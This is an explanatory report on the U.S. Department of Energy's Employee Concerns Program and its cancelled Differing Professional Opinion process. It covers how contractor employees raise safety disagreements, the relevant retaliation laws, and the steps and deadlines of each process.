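# Employee Concerns and Differing Professional Opinions at the U.S. Department of Energy

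## How DOE runs its sites and where a worker can take a disagreement

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons production, the cleanup of waste from decades of that production, and 17 national laboratories. Workers at these sites who think a safety decision or technical judgment is wrong have had two internal channels for raising it. The Employee Concerns Program (ECP) takes almost any complaint about safety, health, security or management. The Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) process took only signed technical objections on environment, safety or health, and put them before a panel of experts. DOE revised or cancelled several dozen of its internal rules in August 2026, and a contract change from that month marks the DPO order as cancelled.

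### Who employs whom

DOE owns its sites but does not run most of them. Companies, universities and partnerships between them operate 16 of the 17 national laboratories under management and operating (M&O) contracts, and federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Contractors also operate most of DOE's other facilities. In a rule on whistleblowers, the Department of Energy (2019) noted that contractor employees far outnumber its own.

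Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory outside Chicago, is a typical case. A company named Fermi Forward Discovery Group operates it under a contract that runs from October 2024 to the end of 2029, according to Fermilab's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract*. The contractor employs the people who run the accelerators and check their safety. DOE keeps a site office there, and a federal contracting officer can change the contract's requirements. Nearby Argonne National Laboratory has the same setup with a different company, UChicago Argonne. *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that the company will continue to manage the lab under a new contract.

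The idea behind the model is that DOE decides what it wants done and the contractor works out how to do it. Nuclear operations were always the main exception, because there the government also wants a say in how the work is done.

Suppose a contractor's engineer thinks a wall is too thin for the earthquake it has to withstand. If her manager disagrees, the next people with authority over the wall may be at DOE, her employer's customer. She would then have to take a complaint about her company to that customer, which may have already approved the wall or may badly want the building finished. A federal engineer with the same worry can tell his own boss, but the contractor has most of the detailed knowledge about the wall.

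DOE, as the customer, is also not always well placed to judge. Camden (2026), in *GAO Urges DOE to Set Clearer Standards for Cleanup Oversight*, reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, had found that DOE lacked clear criteria for evaluating contractor oversight at three nuclear cleanup sites (Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos).

### How a DOE order reaches a contractor

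DOE governs itself through directives, which are orders, policies, manuals and guides. The Department of Energy's *Departmental Directives Program* (2024) is the order that sets the rules for all the others. Under it, drafters should specify goals and requirements and leave the method open where possible, though they may also prescribe the method for high-risk functions such as safety and security.

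A DOE order binds federal staff directly, and they normally have twelve months to implement a new one. It binds a contractor only once its requirements are written into the contract. The drafting office therefore attaches a contractor requirements document, which must stand on its own and cannot simply tell the contractor to follow the order. The contracting officer gives the contractor a chance to assess how the new requirements would affect cost, funding, schedule and technical performance. The requirements then go into the contract, unaltered as far as possible. The officer can impose the change unilaterally on an M&O contractor, but DOE has to negotiate it under other contracts.

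Each laboratory's contract therefore has a list of applicable directives at the back. The Department of Energy's *List of Applicable DOE Directives & External Requirements* (2026) for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State requires the contractor to comply with the directives, "or parts thereof", that appear on it. An order that is not on the list is not a requirement for that contractor.

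Likewise, when DOE cancels an order, the contractor remains bound by it until the contract changes. *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), one of the orders DOE reissued during the August overhaul, repeats this rule. A cancelled order can therefore still apply to contractor employees for a while after it stops applying to federal employees at the same site. It can also lapse at one laboratory weeks before it lapses at another.

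### The ladder

A worker with an objection has several places to take it, and it helps to know what kind of objection it is. The engineer with the thin wall disagrees with a judgment. Nobody need have broken a rule or lied, since two competent people may have run the same numbers with different assumptions. A technician who reports that a colleague signed for an inspection that never took place is alleging wrongdoing, and the main question there is what happened. If either of them then loses a job or a promotion over it, they have a complaint of retaliation, and the question becomes why the employer acted. The engineer could win that case even if she was wrong about the wall, and the wall could still be built as designed, because a retaliation ruling addresses the harm to her career and doesn't settle the engineering dispute.

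For the disagreement itself, the usual order runs from near to far.

1. **The supervisor.** This is the cheapest place to settle a technical dispute, and the person there usually knows the work. It is also often the person whose decision is in question.
2. **The contractor's concerns office.** It sits outside the worker's own chain of managers but inside the same company.
3. **DOE's concerns office.** Here the objection crosses from the employer to the customer. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Worker Safety and Health Concerns*, a table of avenues that predates the current ECP order, describes the program as open to federal and contractor employees alike. The Department of Energy's *DOE Employee Concerns Program* page treats confidentiality as a cornerstone, on the reasoning that some people will come forward only if nobody learns their names.
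4. **The DPO process.** The Department of Energy's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues Involving Environment, Safety and Health* (2011) reserved it for concerns that routine processes could not resolve. The Department of Energy also allowed the transfer of technical concerns from the ECP into it.
5. **The Office of Inspector General (OIG), Congress or the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB).** The OIG is DOE's independent auditor and investigator, and its staple is fraud, waste and abuse. Members of Congress can ask questions in public and control the money. The DNFSB has safety engineers of its own, but it covers only defense nuclear sites, so a Fermilab physicist cannot use it, and it can advise DOE without being able to give it orders.

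Workers can use these channels in any order, and can write to the OIG or a senator on the first day. The higher channels are further removed from the people who made the decision, but they mostly lack anyone whose job is to settle a technical question, such as whether a wall is thick enough. Within DOE, the DPO process was designed to settle such questions, so its cancellation matters more than its modest place on the list suggests.

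### Laws against retaliation

Contractor employees have three main legal protections against retaliation. Under 10 CFR Part 708, a DOE regulation, the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals handles complaints from employees who allege reprisal for a protected disclosure. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which the Department of Labor enforces, forbids retaliation against employees who report violations of that act or the Atomic Energy Act, or who refuse to take part in them. Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, the OIG investigates reprisals against contractor employees who disclose gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, a violation of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

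The better-known Whistleblower Protection Act covers only federal employees. DOE gave this limit as its reason for creating the Part 708 program in 1992.

These protections best fit reports of wrongdoing. The engineer with the thin wall has no falsified record to point to, and under 41 U.S.C. 4712 she would probably have to argue that the wall poses a substantial and specific danger, which is what she and her managers disagree about.

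All three are regulations or statutes, so DOE cannot remove them by cancelling a directive. The same is true of 10 CFR Part 851, DOE's worker safety rule, which requires contractors to give employees a way to report safety concerns without fear of reprisal. The ECP and the DPO process, by contrast, were each based on an order, which the Secretary of Energy or a deputy can cancel.

### Where the two orders came from

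The ECP is older than the DPO process. DOE issued an order on an "Employee Concerns Management System" in January 1993 and replaced it with order 442.1 in February 1999 (Department of Energy 1999). It reissued that order as 442.1A in 2001, an administrative change to reflect the new National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons program (Department of Energy 2001). More than 17 years later, on January 31, 2019, Deputy Secretary Dan Brouillette signed its successor, 442.1B. He told department heads that March that the aim was a consistent program across DOE and the NNSA (Brouillette 2019, *Department of Energy Order 442.1B, Department of Energy Employee Concerns Program*). The DPO process dates from November 16, 2006, when DOE issued a policy, *Differing Professional Opinions on Technical Issues Related to Environment, Safety, and Health* (Department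 of Energy 2006), together with a manual. DOE merged the policy and manual into order 442.2 in July 2011 and amended the order in October 2016.

### Project Velocity

The overhaul that included the DPO order began as Project Velocity. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026) traced it to an October 17 memo and reported that roughly 80 orders were under review, according to a deputy director of Los Alamos National Laboratory. The DNFSB had already raised concerns in a March 17, 2026 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. It said it could not identify which safety standards to review that year because of "apparent recent changes" in how DOE managed and communicated revisions. It asked for a briefing and urged DOE to keep its existing review and comment process, or something like it, so that safety experts could see changes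 as they developed.

DOE announced the results on August 13, by which time the project had been renamed the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative. The department's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) argues that outdated and duplicative requirements take up scientists' time. DOE added that Congress, the GAO and the National Academies had complained of needless complexity in its directives for more than three decades, and it promised to keep strong protections for workers and the public. The complaint about complexity deserves some weight, but it concerns the directives as a whole, and the announcement gives no reason for dropping any particular order.

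The counts of changed directives also differ. Two lawmakers put the total at 46 revised and 4 cancelled. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) gives about 58 revised or cancelled, 34 of them in that laboratory's own contract. Neither source explains how it counted. Mergers might account for some of the gap. At Fermilab, for example, one new security order replaced six old ones, which could count as one change or six.

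DOE's announcement does not name any orders. It links to a page of updated directives, and DOE's *Directives Library* contains only current ones, so readers have to look elsewhere to find out what was removed.

On August 18 DOE and Fermilab's operator changed the list of directives in the laboratory's contract. The table of changes lists Order 442.2, the DPO order, as "Removed" with the explanation "Cancelled Directive". It gives the same explanation for Orders 231.1B on environment, safety and health reporting, 232.2A on occurrence reporting, and 252.1A on technical standards. Order 442.1B, the ECP order, stays on the list with its 2019 date. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, the laboratory's running version of the list, also omits 442.2 and includes 442.1B.

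This is one laboratory's contract, not DOE's master list, but it is good evidence about the DPO order because the explanation describes the directive itself rather than a local decision that Fermilab could do without it. It doesn't show whether DOE plans to replace the DPO. DOE also reissued its scientific integrity order in August, but the Department of Energy's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) covers matters such as research conduct and how staff voice personal opinions on policy, which is different from convening a panel on a technical dispute.

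Other sites may have lost the process on other dates. At Pacific Northwest, the Department of Energy (2026) replaced the entire list by unilateral modification after an email notice on August 13. Where a contract still includes the DPO requirements, the contractor must meet its obligations to employees under them. That may not help employees much, because federal officials screened and decided DPOs under the order that DOE cancelled.

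The lower count comes from Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that write DOE's budget. On November 20, 2026, they asked the OIG to evaluate the project, in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. They object that the changes "eliminate formal dispute-resolution mechanisms" and standardized occurrence and injury reporting, and that DOE has not disclosed who chose the orders or by what criteria. They name no order, but the Fermilab cancellations match theirs in number and roughly in subject, so the phrase about dispute resolution probably refers to the DPO order.

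Murray and Kaptur put four matters to the OIG:

- whom DOE consulted, and whether contractors drafted or unduly influenced the changes
- what safety analysis DOE did, and whether cutting costs was the main motive
- how far the changes weaken federal oversight of contractors
- what they do to DOE's ability to catch cost overruns, worker exposures and other risks early

On the first matter, DOE has openly credited "laboratory leaders" with helping in the review, and at 16 of the 17 laboratories those leaders work for the contractors that must follow the directives. The lawmakers want a briefing on the OIG's plans within 30 days, by December 20. None of the four matters covers dispute resolution, so the OIG could address them all fully without examining what happened to the DPO process.

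## The Employee Concerns Program

The ECP still runs on the 2019 order, 442.1B. Fermilab's contract kept the order unchanged in August 2026, while many neighboring orders got new versions. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Oversight of the Employee Concerns Program* (2023) had already recommended revising the order to define who oversees the program, and DOE managers fully concurred. The order could still come up in a later round of the overhaul, since Berkeley Lab described the August changes as "Phase I" and ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) described them as a first set.

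The order directs the federal staff who run concerns offices at headquarters and in the field, and an attachment covers contractors (DOE, 2019). Each site sets out the details in its own procedure. The *Hanford Site-Wide Employee Concerns Program Procedure* (2024) is a useful example because DOE wrote it for both its own office and its contractors at Hanford, the former plutonium production site in Washington State.

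### What counts as a concern

Brouillette's 2019 memo sets out the order's definition of an employee concern as a good-faith expression that "an activity, policy, or practice" of DOE or its contractors should be improved, modified or terminated. A claim of harassment, intimidation, retaliation or discrimination for raising a concern also counts. The person filing must be a current federal, contractor or subcontractor employee, so this wording excludes former employees.

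To raise a concern, an employee only has to believe honestly that something should be done better. The employee does not have to allege that anyone broke a rule or that anything dangerous happened, and does not have to be right.

Hanford's employee concerns office does not handle equal employment opportunity complaints or matters covered by a union contract. Berkeley Lab's *Employee Concerns Program Description* (2019) assigns grievances and disputes about performance to human resources rather than the program.

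### Filing and intake

Suppose a technician for a Hanford contractor learns that a colleague signed off on a ventilation test without running it. The fans are meant to keep chemical vapor out of a room where eight people work.

DOE encourages employees to raise concerns with their supervisors first but doesn't require it. In *Employee Concerns and Differing Professional Opinion* (2024), Deputy Secretary David Turk told staff that they have the right to go directly to DOE's Employee Concerns Program (ECP). Employees can call their DOE field office's 24-hour hotline or write instead. For written concerns, a DOE brochure (2021) asks for the employee's name, the location, a summary, and whether the concern involves an immediate danger or a national security threat.

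The Hanford staff first sort the concern by how dangerous it is:

- **Imminent danger:** death or serious injury could come before normal procedures could remove the hazard. Staff must see an immediate response, and a schedule for fixing the problem, within 24 hours.
- **Serious:** there is a substantial probability of death or serious physical harm. Staff must evaluate the concern within three working days.
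- **Other than serious:** staff have 20 working days.

If the vapor is toxic, the missing test probably counts as serious. Staff must then notify the appropriate line manager or safety office immediately. Immediate notice makes sense for the eight people in the room, but the line manager may run the group that signed the record.

Next, staff log the concern, give it a case number, assign it to someone and tell the technician they have received it. They ask her for examples and ask who else is looking into it, what she has already tried and what she wants done. They then write up the concern and, where possible, get her agreement that the write-up is accurate. The investigator will work from this wording, and "Nobody ran the March test" would lead to a quite different investigation from "ventilation testing needs attention."

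### Confidentiality and its limits

The technician can file anonymously, without telling the concerns office who she is, or confidentially, in which case the office knows who she is but tells only people who need to know.

Staff must explain the limits of confidentiality to an employee before they proceed with her concern, and Hanford has a form to document that they did. Berkeley Lab lists several limits. The office may have a "duty to act", which requires it to immediately report an imminent threat to safety, the environment or national security. A law or court order may force it to disclose the employee's name. Keeping her name secret may also make a thorough investigation harder.

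The remaining limit on confidentiality is that people may guess who raised a concern. If four people work on the ventilation system and the technician has already complained to one of them, an investigator who asks for the March test data has effectively identified her. DOE's *Department of Energy Employee Concerns Program Guide* (1999) therefore advised staff to ask whether the employee had told anyone else and whether coworkers knew she was pursuing the matter. It also warned that records of concerns could be subject to disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. DOE cancelled the guide along with the old order in 2019, but the questions are still useful.

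Anonymous filing avoids some of this. The Department of Energy lets people use a code name, and UCOR, the cleanup contractor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, tells employees who want to stay anonymous to write from a fictitious email address outside the company's firewall. But staff may be unable to ask the filer follow-up questions or report the result, and they can close an anonymous concern that has too little information to investigate.

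### Investigating, referring or transferring

Staff then decide who will look into the concern. Under the Hanford procedure, they can investigate it themselves, refer it, transfer it or close it.

In a referral, the concerns office sends the concern to another organization, which must report back, and keeps the case open until it has reviewed the answer. In a transfer, the office hands the concern to an organization with jurisdiction and closes its own case. It then has no further responsibility to the technician, though it may check on what happened.

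The procedure gives examples of each, and the missing test fits several. Staff are likely to keep safety concerns from contractor employees, among others, and to refer matters specific to one contractor that the contractor is best placed to resolve. They would transfer fraud to the OIG, and a false signature may be fraud. These are only examples, so the office has a lot of discretion. Berkeley Lab's manager may use more than one method on the same concern, which seems best here because whether the fans work and whether someone committed fraud are separate questions.

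If the Hanford staff keep the case, they first try to resolve it informally, and may suggest mediation if everyone agrees. If that fails, they interview people, read the logs and inspect the equipment. This suits the technician's concern well, because an investigator who isn't an expert on ventilation can still find out whether a test took place, for example by checking whether the instrument holds readings from that day.

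If the staff refer the case to her employer, they set a due date for it to send a summary of the investigation, its findings, any corrective actions and the supporting documents. The 1999 guide suggested allowing 30 days, while the Hanford procedure lets the staff choose the date. The staff must then review whether the reply is adequate. At Berkeley Lab, the manager who refers a concern still makes the final decision and can investigate further if the reply is inadequate.

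At Hanford, the technician's immediate supervisor may not investigate unless she agrees. An exception applies when a case needs the expertise or history of her own part of the organization. Someone at a level above the supervisor, possibly the supervisor's own boss, then investigates.

Staff should tell the employee "when possible" before they refer or transfer her concern. For a transfer, they must also remind her that the new organization may learn her name. If they keep the case, they must update her on its status.

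### Deadlines and closure

The order sets a goal of closing a concern within 90 calendar days of receiving it, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE Retools Employee Concerns Program* (2019), though closure can take longer depending on the circumstances. Local procedures allow more time. Hanford's goal for concerns unrelated to safety or health is 90 working days, or about 18 weeks, and Berkeley Lab's general goal is 120 calendar days.

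A Hanford investigation can find a concern substantiated, partially substantiated, not substantiated or indeterminate. "Not substantiated" means that the investigator found too little evidence to support the allegation, and "indeterminate" means that the evidence was conflicting or inconclusive. The technician's concern may well be found indeterminate if the colleague insists that he ran the test and lost the data.

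Staff must tell the employee the result of her concern. If she has new information, they consider whether to look at it again. If she is unhappy with the outcome, they tell her about other ways to pursue the concern, but the procedure does not include an appeal.

Hanford staff can also close the case before anyone has fixed the fans, as long as they have investigated it and documented the resolution. The file can list corrective actions as "anticipated", so the technician could get a notice that her concern was substantiated and closed while the fans remained untested.

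The Hanford case file can also include the category and priority of the concern, any referral or transfer, the finding, the basis for closure and the date staff notified her. Federal ECP managers must enter the types and numbers of concerns in a DOE-wide database so that headquarters can follow trends. Contractors have their own systems, and the DOE Office of Inspector General found that they emailed headquarters spreadsheets of summary figures. If the technician had gone to her company's office instead, her case would probably have reached headquarters as part of a total.

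### Two layers of offices

On the federal side, the ECP Director works at headquarters in the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. The Director develops the program's requirements, maintains the database and must set up training for the managers. The heads of DOE's program and field offices choose those managers and provide their resources.

Each federal manager must write a local plan, assess the program within a year of the plan's approval, and reassess it at least every two years. The Office of Enterprise Assessments, DOE's internal office for independent safety and security reviews, is supposed to judge whether the programs work. But the order did not make clear who must ensure that managers meet these requirements, so the inspectors wanted it revised.

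The contractor requirements document for the Department of Energy's (DOE's) 2001 order required contractors only to help DOE resolve concerns, tell employees that they may report concerns, and cooperate with assessments. It did not require contractors to have their own concerns offices, although some contracts may have done so separately. The contract for the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado had a separate clause on employee concerns. A later modification deleted that clause and replaced the 2001 document with the 2019 one.

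The programs written under the 2019 document are much more extensive. Contractors must accept, process and resolve concerns themselves. If the contract requires a written plan, the DOE contracting officer approves it. At Hanford, the concerns office must also notify the contracting officer when a contractor employee files a formal retaliation complaint, and must give DOE data on its cases on request. DOE assesses each new contractor program within a year of approving its plan and at least every two years after that.

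The contractor's ECP manager is usually close to the top of the organization. At Hanford, the manager reports to a member of the senior executive team and has direct access to the chief executive or president. Berkeley Lab's manager works independently of line management and can go straight to the laboratory director. This protects the manager from supervisors who are the subject of a concern, but not from the company, which still pays the manager's salary. At DOE's Savannah River Site in South Carolina, a contractor dismissed its ECP manager.

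### What changed in 2019

The main differences between the two orders are these:

| | 2001 order (442.1A) | 2019 order (442.1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on who investigates | Not the immediate supervisor's organization, unless the employee agrees | No equivalent rule |
| Time to close | No target | Goal of 90 calendar days |
| Reports from local managers | Quarterly and annual | No periodic reports, but entries in a DOE-wide database |
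| Self-assessment | At least once a year | Within a year of approval, then at least every two years |
| Contractors | Help DOE, inform employees, cooperate with assessments | Run a program of their own |

Soon after DOE published the new order, ExchangeMonitor reported that the order had dropped the supervisor rule and the periodic reports. It described the old rule as barring the immediate supervisor from investigating, but the 2001 text went further and required an organization other than the supervisor's to investigate. The 2001 text also warned against choosing outsiders with a conflict of interest.

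Some sites still provide some protection. Berkeley Lab's manager must look for real or perceived conflicts of interest and document how the office dealt with them. When Hanford revised its procedure under the 2019 order, it kept a ban on the supervisor but not on the rest of the supervisor's organization. The technician's protection now depends more on where she works. At a site with no such ban, she would have to rely on the concerns office to spot the conflict.

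Despite the loss of the periodic reports, the ECP Director must still give officials and employees information on trends, lessons learned and how well the programs work. But local managers no longer have to write regular reports, so there is less to consult if headquarters doesn't produce a report.

Brouillette called the changes "important improvements" that would strengthen the program. Besides consistency, he wanted the program to give employees an independent and formal avenue and to support a culture in which people raise problems without fear. The new closing goal and the larger role for contractors fit those aims. He gave no reason for dropping the supervisor rule. DOE may have dropped it because the people who understand a system often all work in the same organization. Hanford's exception covers that situation, though, and DOE could have added it to the order and kept the rule.

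### The design on paper

The program's main strength is its breadth. A technician who notices a missing test can call without first deciding whether it is a safety problem, a quality problem or fraud. She can also bypass her supervisor and ask the office to keep her name confidential.

Referral to the contractor is harder to judge. The contractor knows the ventilation system, has the records and can fix the fans, so it makes sense to ask it. But it is the organization the technician complained about, and it chooses what goes into the reply. A careful concerns office can partly address this by asking for the raw test data and interviewing her coworkers itself.

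This works much less well for a technical disagreement. Suppose the colleague did run the test, but the technician thinks it measures airflow in the wrong place. The staff can't settle that by checking logbooks or interviewing witnesses. Hanford's procedure lists technical questions best answered by a specialist among the concerns to refer, and the specialist may well work for the contractor that chose the test. The staff would then have to judge whether the specialist's answer was adequate, often without the expertise to do so.

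The 1999 guide offered a partial remedy, an optional "concern review panel" that could include outside experts and recommend a resolution. The Hanford and Berkeley Lab programs let staff consult experts but have no such panel.

DOE's intended remedy was the DPO process, which it was still recommending to employees in 2024. UCOR's notice to employees also refers them to the process, citing the order that DOE has since cancelled. Without that process, the technician would depend on the concerns office to find an independent expert, and on the contractor or DOE's own managers to accept the expert's answer.

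## The Differing Professional Opinion process, step by step

DOE has cancelled the DPO process, and the list of directives that Fermilab now works under includes no replacement order. DOE probably cancelled it in the August overhaul, because the order was still on the DNFSB's list of DOE directives of interest in February. Until the cancellation, DOE's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues* (2011) set the rules.

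Contractors whose contracts still include the DPO requirements must tell employees every year that they can file, give them reasonable time and resources to do so, protect them from retaliation, help DOE resolve the case and report on any follow-up work. Because DOE's part of the process no longer exists, some contractors could now be telling employees that they can file DPOs that nobody at DOE will handle.

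The closest thing still in force to the Differing Professional Opinion process is the scientific integrity order that DOE reissued on August 5. In it, DOE forbids staff to suppress alternative scientific opinions and promises them access to a process for resolving scientific integrity concerns. The order describes that process in one sentence, which requires an official to provide "advice or facilitation" but includes no panel, deadline or appeal. The order would help the engineer with the thin wall if her manager had suppressed her calculation. If he had read it carefully and still thought the wall was fine, she would have no integrity concern to raise, because nobody would have suppressed anything.

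### What counted as a DPO

Anyone working on a DOE project could file, whether they worked for DOE, a contractor or a subcontractor. The order did not cover DOE's naval reactors program or its Bonneville Power Administration, which sells electricity from federal dams in the Northwest.

DOE defined a DPO as an opinion on a technical issue of environment, safety or health that met three conditions:

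1. It differed from an earlier management decision, a stated position, or an established policy or practice.
2. The employee thought that nobody had considered it adequately.
3. If nobody addressed it, there was a reasonable probability of a significant negative impact on environment, safety or health.

The second condition depended only on what the employee thought, so a manager could not dismiss a DPO by showing that he had spent months on the question. The third condition was not worded that way, so someone other than the employee could decide that the harm was too unlikely or too small, and the order did not define "reasonable" or "significant". Under the looser screening instructions, the DPO Manager was to verify that the concern involved technical issues that "could impact" environment, safety or health. A strict DPO Manager might have held a filer to the full third condition, while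 a lenient one might have left the question of probability to the panel, where it belongs.

A footnote in the order gives one example of an issue that could go through the process and one that could not. The first is an operation in which chemicals could react and release chlorine on workers, and the safety analysis or the design does not properly address the reaction. An employee could raise this through the process because the existing analysis is the stated position, the employee thinks it missed something, and chlorine can kill people. The employee would still need to give some reason to think the chemicals could come into contact.

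The second example is an employee who can't perform a task because of a bad back. DOE treated this as a personnel issue, even though it concerns the employee's health. It could arguably pass all three conditions, since a manager assigned the task, the employee thinks the manager ignored his back, and he may well get hurt. But it fails earlier, because it isn't a technical issue. If he had argued instead that the lifting procedure allows loads that would injure most people, a specialist could have checked the claim, and it would probably have qualified.

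### What the process left out

The order listed several kinds of issue that the process would generally not review:

- administrative matters, such as how DOE runs its review and comment procedures
- personnel matters, such as ratings and work assignments
- contract matters, such as fees or schedule, that had nothing to do with a technical safety issue
- collective bargaining, and anything that belonged in a grievance or a personnel appeal
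- fraud, waste and abuse, which the DPO Manager had to refer to the OIG
- anonymous submissions and those with a request for confidentiality
- issues that DOE had already considered and addressed through the DPO process, unless there was significant new information

The Hanford technician had two possible complaints about the fans. The one about where the test measured the airflow could have qualified as a DPO, but the one about a false signature fell under the exclusion for fraud.

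The exclusion for settled matters covered only issues that had already been through the DPO process. A manager's decision did not exclude an issue, since the definition of a DPO required the employee to disagree with an existing decision, position or practice.

The ban on anonymous and confidential filing was the most important exclusion for anyone afraid of reprisal. The ban had practical reasons, since the panel might have to question the filer, and she had the right to suggest experts and to appeal. But it also meant that others soon learned who she was. The DPO Manager had to send a copy of each accepted DPO to the DOE line manager responsible for the issue, and the final decision later went to the filer's own management.

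DOE directed people who wanted confidentiality to the Employee Concerns Program (ECP), so workers apparently could not have both confidentiality and a formal expert panel.

### Filing

An employee had to try the ordinary channels first, such as talking to a supervisor, commenting on a draft or going to a local concerns office. This was mostly advice in DOE's *Differing Professional Opinions Manual for Technical Issues Involving Environment, Safety and Health* (2006), but the 2011 order made it a requirement. The order did not set a minimum time or require a written refusal, so the engineer could probably have met the requirement with a couple of documented meetings.

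She then had to write the DPO herself. The first question on DOE's *Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) Submittal Form* is whether the issue involves an imminent danger that would justify stopping work immediately. Later questions cover what the issue is, what DOE should do about it, what could happen if nothing changes, which experts should sit on the panel, what they should read, and what the filer has already tried. She must give her name and contact details and certify that the information is true.

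This is far more work than calling a concerns hotline. The instructions called for the technical basis of the predicted harm, if possible, and copies of the relevant documents or enough detail to find them. For the wall, that would mean the design calculation, the earthquake assumptions behind it and her own competing numbers. Having to recommend an action could also be awkward for someone who is sure a design is wrong but doesn't know how to fix it. But a panel that gets such a file can start on the engineering at once, and the order required employers to give people reasonable time and resources to use the process.

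The completed form went to a DPO Manager. In 2006, the Department of Energy planned for two of these managers, one for the NNSA and one for everything else. By December 2025, DOE's web page on the process listed six, divided by type of facility. Most held senior safety posts. But the DPO Manager for Office of Nuclear Energy facilities was the head of DOE's Idaho Operations Office, so a DPO about work under that office would have gone to the person in charge of it. The order partly addressed this problem by requiring DOE to name an alternate for each DPO Manager, who could step in if the manager had a real or perceived conflict of interest.

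### Screening and imminent danger

The DPO Manager opened a file, gave the case a control number and had 10 working days to decide whether to accept it. If information was missing, he returned the submission with his reasons. The filer could add the information and resubmit under the same number, but the schedule restarted from the new date. If only part of the submission was within scope, he had to accept that part and explain why he left out the rest.

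If the manager rejected a DPO as out of scope, the process ended, because the appeal procedure covered only final decisions. The manager could suggest another route, such as the ECP, but did not have to. The 2006 manual had required DPO Managers to act as ombudsmen for filers and, where appropriate, help them shape their DPOs to fit the process. The 2011 order kept the screening role but dropped the ombudsman role.

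When a DPO involved imminent danger, the DPO Manager had to forward the available information to line management immediately so that managers could begin their own review and protect people and property. The acceptance review went ahead at the same time. As in the ECP, the managers who received the warning could be the ones who had decided that the equipment was safe.

Filing a DPO did not stop the work in dispute. An Under Secretary, one of the few officials just below the Deputy Secretary, could stop or curtail the work if necessary until DOE had resolved the DPO. Unless that happened, the contractor in the wall example could pour the concrete while the panel was still reading the calculations. If the engineer then won the argument, fixing the wall would be much more expensive, which would give everybody a reason to conclude that it was good enough. A filer in her position would have been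 wise to ask for a pause in the box for recommended actions.

### The decision-maker and the panel

Once DOE accepted a case, the Under Secretary assigned it to a Final Decision Manager, who had to be either a Secretarial Officer (the head of one of DOE's major offices) or a senior manager qualified under DOE's standard for technical safety managers. A Secretarial Officer did not need that qualification.

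The DPO Manager then appointed a panel of experts in consultation with the Final Decision Manager. Under the 2006 manual, the Final Decision Manager had picked the panel alone. The change was an improvement because it gave the person who would receive the advice less control over who gave it.

The panel could have as few as one member. The chair had to be a DOE employee, and at least one member, who could be the chair, had to have technical knowledge of the subject. The filer could suggest experts, and the panel had to include one of them "where practicable". A sole member had to meet both requirements, so the filer's nominee could serve alone only if he or she worked for DOE.

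The panel could interview people, inspect records, and request documents and technical help through the DPO Manager. It had to talk with the filer as needed to clarify her concern. The older manual required the panel to meet the filer within 10 working days of getting the case, but the 2011 wording let a panel that found the paperwork clear finish its review without speaking to her. Skipping that conversation seems unwise, even if it saved a few hours, because people who disagree about a calculation often find the source of the disagreement only when they go through it together.

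At the end, the panel wrote a report with its recommendations and any dissenting opinions, and sent it to the Final Decision Manager with a copy to the DPO Manager. The filer had a right to the final decision and a documented basis for it, but the order did not require anyone to show her the report. If the panel rejected her view of the wall by two to one, she might never have learned that one member agreed with her.

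### The decision, the follow-up and the appeal

The Final Decision Manager could accept or reject the panel's advice. To take a different action from the one the panel recommended, the manager needed the Under Secretary's agreement and had to note the difference in the decision. This was probably the strongest protection in the order, because a manager couldn't reject the panel's recommendation unless a more senior official shared the responsibility.

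Any action that the decision required also needed the agreement of the Secretarial Officer with authority to carry it out. If the Final Decision Manager ordered a thicker wall, the head of the office paying for the building could object, and the Under Secretary would settle the dispute. There is a fair argument for this rule, because that office had the budget and would be responsible for the finished building. But it meant that an engineer could win before the panel and the Final Decision Manager and still not get the thicker wall.

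The DPO Manager tracked the resulting actions to completion and sent reminders to anyone five working days behind schedule. If DOE missed the date for a follow-up action, the manager had to explain the delay to both the filer and the Under Secretary. A filer could withdraw a DPO at any time before the decision. DOE could still pursue the issue outside the process. If it chose not to, the manager had to record why.

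A filer who disagreed with the decision first had to ask for a meeting with the Final Decision Manager or the manager's delegate. The manager could then change the decision. If the manager did not, the filer could appeal in writing to the Under Secretary, explaining why the decision still failed to protect people or the environment. The Under Secretary, whose decision closed the matter, could call back the same panel, appoint a new one, or decide without a panel.

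### The clock

The order set a time limit for each step. Some limits ran from the date of acceptance and others from the previous step, so this section converts them to one running count. The count assumes that everyone uses all the time allowed and that there are no public holidays.

| Step | Limit in working days | Running total | Weeks since filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO Manager accepts the case | 10 from filing | 10 | 2 |
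| Under Secretary assigns Final Decision Manager | 15 from acceptance | 25 | 5 |
| DPO Manager appoints panel | 25 from acceptance | 35 | 7 |
| Panel reports | 65 from acceptance | 75 | 15 |
| Final Decision Manager decides | 15 from the report | 90 | 18 |
| Filer appeals | 35 from the decision | 125 | 25 |
| Under Secretary decides the appeal | 45 from the appeal | 170 | 34 |

A case that stayed on schedule took up to 90 working days (18 weeks), and an appeal could bring the total to 170 working days (34 weeks). If DOE used all the time it was allowed to appoint the panel, the experts had 40 working days for their review. The other 50 went to screening, appointments and the decision.

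The filer had 35 working days to appeal, but that included 10 for her to request the meeting and 15 more for DOE to hold it. If both sides used their full time, she had about 10 working days left to write the appeal. The 35 days were still more than the 21 working days allowed by the 2006 manual.

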